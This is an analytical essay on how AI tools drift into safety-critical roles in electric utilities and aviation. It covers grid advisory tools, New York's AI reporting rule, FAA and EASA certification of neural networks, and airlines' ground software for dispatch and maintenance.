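The 15-minute test misses some AI tools. An office tool that summarises maintenance plans can fail without affecting the grid for hours, so a utility can reasonably treat it as ordinary software. Buying it may then involve only the technology department and a data privacy review. Nobody from the control room needs to approve it, because the control room does not officially use it.

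Suppose planners use the tool to summarise 200 requests a week to take equipment out of service, and run a full grid simulation on the 30 that look risky. At first they read every request and use the summaries as a reminder. After six months without trouble, they read only the summaries. One summary omits that a repair on a nearby line will last three days longer than planned, so a second request looks harmless and planners approve it without a simulation. An operator then faces a weaker grid than the plan assumed, even though the tool is accurately described as advisory and does not control any equipment.

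Tools can also move towards operations by gaining features. EPRI's aLLarMa began by answering questions about alarms, and in 2026 EPRI added suggested actions. Another EPRI project, Raphson, is an assistant for engineers who carry out grid studies. EPRI wants one of Raphson's agents to check and update the settings of protective relays, the devices that disconnect a faulty line automatically. Raphson runs in an engineer's web browser, outside the control room, but a wrong relay setting can black out customers without any operator making a decision. One of EPRI's design objectives is to keep a record of the assistant's decisions, and engineers approve the scope of its work and review its results. The utility still has to make sure that engineers check the results carefully before approving them.

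There appears to be no publicly documented case of AI introduced as office or advisory software causing a blackout or a nuclear incident. In the nearest precedent, which involved ordinary software, the alarm system at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working on August 14, 2003, without warning its operators. They received no alarms and assumed the grid was healthy while their lines were failing, and the blackout that followed cut power to about 50 million people. NERC's standards now require a monitor that alerts operators when their alarm software stops, but it would not detect an AI assistant that keeps running and ranks an urgent alarm too low.

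The lack of a documented case is only weak reassurance. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, Wilden (2026) reports an expert's view that few utilities could reconstruct what information an AI system had used, how it had acted and why. If that is right, an investigator could trace a bad decision to an operator and never learn that an AI summary had left something out.

On September 17, 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their AI policies, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The utilities must also report twice a year and say whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI. The commission plans to compare the policies with accepted frameworks for governing AI.

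If an inventory records only what each tool is for, a utility could truthfully list "document search" or "outage summaries" without mentioning that operating staff depend on them. The commission could also ask who reads the output, which operating decisions follow from it, and what staff would do if the tool were wrong or unavailable. A utility could ask its control-room staff the same questions every six months, and give any tool they have come to rely on the same review as a tool first introduced in the control room.

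## AI in aircraft and AI in airline and air traffic operations

A utility's office tool can be exempt from the strictest grid rules because its failure would not harm the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes. In aviation, the rules depend mainly on whether the software is part of the aircraft. If a neural network runs on equipment installed in an airliner, a regulator must approve that equipment before passengers fly with it. Software that an airline buys to predict which pump will fail or which route will burn the least fuel usually needs no certification, although the flight depends on both the pump and the route.

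An airline can start using an AI tool on the ground within months, but getting one into the cockpit takes much longer. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, worked with the FAA for over a year on a small network that only suggests a cruising altitude.

### Where the chain from requirement to code breaks

Developers of conventional flight software must link each function to a written requirement and show by testing that the function meets it, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains. An engineer can point to the lines of code that sound a landing-gear alarm, and can also trace each line back to the requirement it serves. If a line serves no requirement, it may be a mistake.

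Daedalean, a Swiss company, developed a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image, and studied the system with the FAA, according to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*. The system helps the pilot of a small aircraft line up with the runway if GPS fails. Designers can write a requirement that the network must locate the runway from three miles away in rain, but they can't identify the weights that handle rain, because training adjusts thousands of weights together. The FAA concluded in its 2024 plan for AI in aircraft, *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, that this breaks the links between requirements and design.

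Engineers also can't work backwards from the code to find out what a network has learned. If most runways in the training images had lights along their edges, the network may have learned to look for lights, and engineers might find out only when it missed an unlit runway. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can run all of the code, so measuring how much of it the tests have run doesn't help either.

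The training and test images therefore have to specify much of what written requirements used to specify. Suppose the designers list five kinds of light, six kinds of weather, four runway surfaces, three slopes and ten distances. That makes 3,600 combinations, or 180,000 images at 50 per combination. The designers must also keep some runways out of training, or the test may only show that the network has memorized the runways it was trained on. In the Daedalean study, the network also identified runways in test flights that were not in its training data.

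Even a large test proves little about rare errors. By the 3/n rule for failure-free testing, 3,000 approaches without a mistake show only that the network errs less than once in 1,000, while the limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion. Designers can narrow the gap by adding a monitor that compares the network's answer with another source and rejects the answer if they disagree. If the network errs once in 1,000 approaches and the monitor misses one error in 1,000, a wrong answer gets through once in a million approaches. This holds only if the network and monitor fail independently, so a second camera would make a poor monitor because fog would affect both cameras.

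Engineers also train a network on powerful computers and then move it to a much smaller computer on the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that this can introduce subtle differences, so engineers have to test the version that will fly.

Collision avoidance is an easier case. Older systems follow rules that people wrote for particular encounters. The FAA notes that the latest standards, known as ACAS X, replace those rules with weighted models of risk developed through machine learning. The result is essentially a very large table of advice, and engineers can look up any entry. Researchers have compressed an experimental version for drones from more than two gigabytes to a few megabytes by training small networks to imitate the table, and they can check each network against it. The networks also have only five inputs, few enough to make mathematical proofs about their behavior feasible.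 In 2017 a team led by Guy Katz at Stanford proved that some of the networks obeyed certain safety rules throughout a set range of inputs, and found one that broke a rule.

A network that interprets runway images may take a million inputs, one for each pixel, and there is no table of right answers for those images. A method that works for a network that imitates a known calculation may therefore not work for one that interprets camera images.

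### The FAA's distinction between learned and learning AI

The roadmap that the FAA signed in July 2024 divides AI into "learned" AI, which stops changing before anyone uses it, and "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. If a runway network retrained itself after each landing, the aircraft would soon carry a network that nobody had tested. The FAA would then have to approve how the network learns, which the agency regards as a research problem and a lower priority.

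The developer of a learned system may collect images in service and train a new version, but each version must go through safety assurance before it flies. Aviation therefore keeps the sixth validation step, renewed approval after changes, which the supplier of a hospital's documentation software can usually skip. This step also delays improvements. At the panel Evans covered, Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, an air taxi developer, said regulators and industry still need a way to update trained models without complete recertification.

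Kyle Ford of Collins told the same panel that a frozen model means "same input, same output every time". Tests are therefore repeatable, though the model can still be wrong. A camera also almost never records exactly the same image twice, so engineers need to know how much the output changes when the light changes slightly.

The FAA wants companies to start using AI where a mistake would do little harm. Engineers assign aircraft software a level from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. In 2024, the agency thought regulators might agree on ways to assure highly critical machine-learning systems between 2027 and 2029. It planned to publish position papers on particular uses in early 2026 but set no date for general guidance.

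In its roadmap, the FAA also addresses the language used to describe AI, writing that "AI cannot be a copilot", although it can perform autopilot functions. The agency is concerned that a pilot who thinks of a system as a colleague may expect it to fail as a person would, and may be unsure who is responsible when it fails. The FAA holds the designer responsible unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere.

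Where the usual methods don't fit, the FAA and NASA are studying three broad properties that a developer would have to demonstrate: intent, correctness and innocuity. For the runway network, the developer would first show that "find the runway" describes what the pilot needs, then that the network finds the runway in the listed conditions, and finally that nothing else it does creates an unacceptable hazard. The FAA considers innocuity the hardest to demonstrate, because engineers may be unable to identify the ways a network can go wrong.

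In June 2026 the FAA published *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a research report that recommends new standards and certification processes for AI. It also recommends more research on monitoring AI in real time and on how people work with it. These recommendations are compatible with the roadmap's principle of using existing rules wherever they are adequate, because the FAA can keep its limits on how often a system may fail and still need new ways to show that a neural network meets them. The research ended in September 2024, so the report is weaker evidence about the methods available in 2026 than its publication date suggests.

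A month later, Paul, Prince and colleagues, most of them at GE Aerospace, published a worked example at the strictest level. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies the three properties to a system that lines an aircraft up with the runway. The FAA sponsored the work, which sets out how a developer could argue that such a system is safe but isn't an approval of one.

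### European rules and the joint standard

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started with general guidance, while the FAA started with individual projects. EASA sorts AI by how it relates to the person using it. Level 0 covers automated analysis with no link to decisions. At level 1, AI assists a person. At level 2, it makes some decisions or acts under a person's oversight, and at level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention. A tool that only advises can still need strict testing, because these levels measure independence and harm is measured separately, on levels A to E.

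EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, partly to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers levels 1 and 2. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also issued draft guidance that extends to level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

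Pilots' unions have most reason to object to Level 3. The Air Line Pilots Association campaigns against any airliner flying with fewer than two pilots. Its members' jobs are at stake, but the regulator, EASA, reached a similar conclusion about current technology in 2025. It said that researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot alone at the controls during cruise would be as safe as two.

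The FAA and EASA accept the same standard for conventional software, so manufacturers can prepare one set of evidence for both. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write technical standards, has been working since 2019 on a shared standard for AI. The draft is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It adds a development process for the data and the trained model to the existing processes for systems, software and hardware.

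The first version will cover only frozen models trained on labelled examples, according to The Air Current, and only levels C and D, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. The committee could not agree on guidance for levels A and B. EASA similarly will not initially accept machine learning at those levels.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the committee's target for the standard. That month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. EUROCAE expects some supporting papers in mid-2027.

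The regulators also want different things from the standard. EASA needs it in time for its own rules. The FAA is concerned that it focuses on how developers build a model rather than how well the finished model works. A company could document every step of training and still produce a network that fails to detect unlit runways. The FAA wants developers to set requirements for the finished model and show that it meets them. These would cover, for example, its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and its behaviour outside the conditions it was designed for.

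Bezzecchi and colleagues work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, which would save money if one approval served both markets. They warn that the cost of doing the work twice could keep useful safety systems off aircraft. That is plausible for a small supplier, and it is a reason to agree on one set of evidence, but not to accept weaker evidence.

### What regulators have approved for flight

The clearest American approval covers a method of showing compliance. Collins chose its cruise-altitude function because the risk was low. The function is at level D, the pilot decides whether to follow its advice, and the network replaces a slower conventional calculation. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its limits, its training data and its test results. The two then agreed on what evidence would satisfy the rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. Bezzecchi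 and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report this as proof that a company can certify machine learning under existing processes, but it does not establish that any airline flies with the function.

Daedalean sought certification at a higher level, C, for PilotEye, which uses cameras to detect other aircraft. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the company expected approval by early 2025. By June 2025 the FAA and EASA had completed two of four audits, and the expected date had moved to the end of that year, according to the trade publication AIN (2025). Destinus (2026), which planned to use Daedalean's technology in unmanned aircraft, announced in January that it had completed its purchase of the company for 180 million Swiss francs and that civil work would continue. It is unclear whether PilotEye has been certified.

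Europe's first AI approvals in aviation might be for a system that warns pilots when they are likely to run off the end of a runway, followed by one that detects traffic, according to Dubois in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. At EASA's conference in September 2026, attendees were voting to award a medal, which is not a safety approval, to the best of ten AI systems, including one that helps flight crews compare options.

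The companies may have missed their dates because the networks failed a test, the regulators needed more time or the schedules were too optimistic. Whatever the reason, wanting to be first to market has not been enough to get a product approved. A maker of aircraft equipment may feel as much pressure from rivals as a hospital does, but it can't respond by skipping the tests, as a hospital buying documentation software can.

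### What airlines and the FAA use on the ground

In the United States, an airline's dispatcher plans each flight and shares responsibility for it with the captain. Since 2021 Alaska Airlines has used Flyways, a machine-learning system from Airspace Intelligence that suggests better routes to dispatchers. The airline first tried it for six months, and said that dispatchers accepted about a third of its recommendations and saved 480,000 gallons of fuel. Starting with a trial and having dispatchers check each proposal was reasonable, but the published results measure savings. A safety test would also count how often the system proposed routes that dispatchers had to reject because of weather or fuel, and how often dispatchers accepted such routes by mistake.

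Delta Air Lines uses data from its aircraft to predict which parts will fail. It has said that maintenance cancellations fell from more than 5,600 in 2010 to 55 in 2018. The fall is large enough to suggest that prediction helped, although newer aircraft and more spare parts could explain some of it. Cancellations are also an incomplete measure of safety, because they can fall when an airline misses faults as well as when it finds them early.

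The FAA also uses AI itself, and one project followed criticism that it had failed to use its own data. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport in records from October 2021 to December 2024. The board's chair said the FAA could have used those records at any time to see that there was a problem. That spring the FAA said it was using machine learning and language models to search incident reports and other data for similar dangers. It identified such dangers in Las Vegas, changed how controllers handled helicopters there, and reported 30% fewer collision alerts within three weeks.

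This is a sensible use of AI, because people can check each danger it finds before they act. But three weeks is too short to rule out chance, and the figure reflects the new procedures more than the accuracy of the search. The FAA could test the search by running it on records from before several past accidents and counting how often it ranked the airport where the accident happened near the top. It would also need to count the safe airports that ranked just as high. Even an accurate search would not have helped at Washington if nobody had acted on the result.

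### Savings or peer pressure

At $2.50 a gallon, the fuel Alaska saved in its trial was worth $1.2 million, or $2.4 million a year. If the software cost $1 million a year, the airline would have had good reason to buy it even if no rival used it. Delays and cancellations give airlines a similar reason. In December 2022 Southwest Airlines cancelled about 16,900 flights after a storm, partly because its crew-scheduling software, which its pilots' union had complained about for years, could not keep up. The episode cost more than $1 billion, which gave Southwest reason to want better software regardless of what its competitors did. The FAA was about 3,000 air traffic controllers short of its target in 2025, so it has its own reason to want tools that save staff time.

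Savings are enough to explain why airlines bought tools like these, but peer pressure could still have made them buy sooner or test less. Airlines that share a supplier may also buy the same tool without copying each other. A better test would compare airlines with similar fuel bills and delays, and check whether they bought a tool sooner when their closest competitors already had it. Peer pressure should matter most for tools whose benefits are hard to measure, such as a chatbot that answers mechanics' questions. Airlines can measure fuel use precisely, so they have less need to judge a routing tool by who else uses it.

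The moderator of the panel that Evans covered, who had spent 20 years at the FAA, said that advanced flight systems usually reached business aircraft first because their operators had both a reason to pay for certification and the money to do it. He expected machine learning to follow the same pattern.

Peer influence is easier to document among regulators. *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pham, 2024) acknowledges that EASA's pioneering work, and the industry's response to it, helped inform the FAA's plan. The FAA also drew on EASA's methods.

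### How ground software reaches the flight

In July 2020 a Boeing 737 left Birmingham, England, more than 1,200 kilograms heavier than its paperwork showed. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch traced the error to software that assigned a child's weight to passengers with the title "Miss". Pilots use the aircraft's weight to set take-off thrust and speeds. The difference was too small to endanger this flight, but certified cockpit equipment could not have corrected it because that equipment was using the wrong figure. An engineer could find the faulty rule because the software was ordinary code, whereas a trained model might make a similar mistake for reasons that nobody could locate.

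Maintenance software can have a larger effect. Suppose 50 pumps in a fleet wear out each year. A model flags 45 of them, and routine inspections find four of the other five, so one fails in service. If the airline then drops the inspections because the model is so good, five fail, even though the model is as accurate as before.

Airlines can't make every such change on their own. The FAA approves their maintenance programmes, so an airline normally needs the agency's agreement to drop a required inspection. But it can often add a tool that changes where mechanics look first without altering the approved programme. The FAA also approves flight simulators, and the law limits pilots' working hours, though a schedule can meet every legal limit and still leave a crew tired.

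For everything else, US airlines rely on a federally required safety management system. When an airline introduces or revises a system, it must look for hazards, judge the risk, control any risk it finds unacceptable and monitor whether the controls work. The FAA oversees this process, but the rules set no minimum accuracy for dispatch or maintenance models. An airline with good analysts may test a model thoroughly, while another may only record that "a dispatcher reviews all recommendations."

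| Validation step | Network installed in an aircraft | Airline's software on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and hazard analysis | Required, and sets the level of testing | Required, but the airline judges the risk |
| Independent testing | Regulator or its delegates examine the evidence | Usually not required |
| Local testing | Tests of the equipment as installed | Airline decides how much |
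| Staged introduction | Flight tests, starting with low-risk functions | Airline decides |
| Monitoring and incident reporting | Required for the aircraft and its equipment | Required for risk controls, with no set measure of accuracy |
| Renewed approval after changes | Safety assurance for each new version | Airline must assess revisions, if the supplier discloses them |

EASA (2026) has proposed a way to decide which ground tools need formal qualification. A tool may not need it if its output gets a full, independent check. If an organisation relies on the output for safety without such a check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. For example, a routing tool could go without qualification if conventional flight-planning software recalculates the fuel and a dispatcher checks the weather, but a maintenance model that replaces inspections would need it. The distinction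 is useful, but a tool's category can change after launch, since a dispatcher who has accepted 500 good routes may check the next one less closely.

AI can also become part of the safety process. The FAA lists supporting risk management and drafting training manuals among the possible uses of AI in flight operations. One of the finalists at EASA's conference helps engineers with certification requirements. The FAA warns that AI can produce false material and holds companies responsible for whatever they submit. If an airline used a language model to draft the hazard analysis for its new maintenance software, an omission could weaken every later step. Mechanics and dispatchers could reduce that risk by listing the hazards themselves before they read the draft.

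An airline could also test its maintenance model before relying on it. It would keep the routine inspections for a year and count the worn pumps that inspectors found but the model missed.
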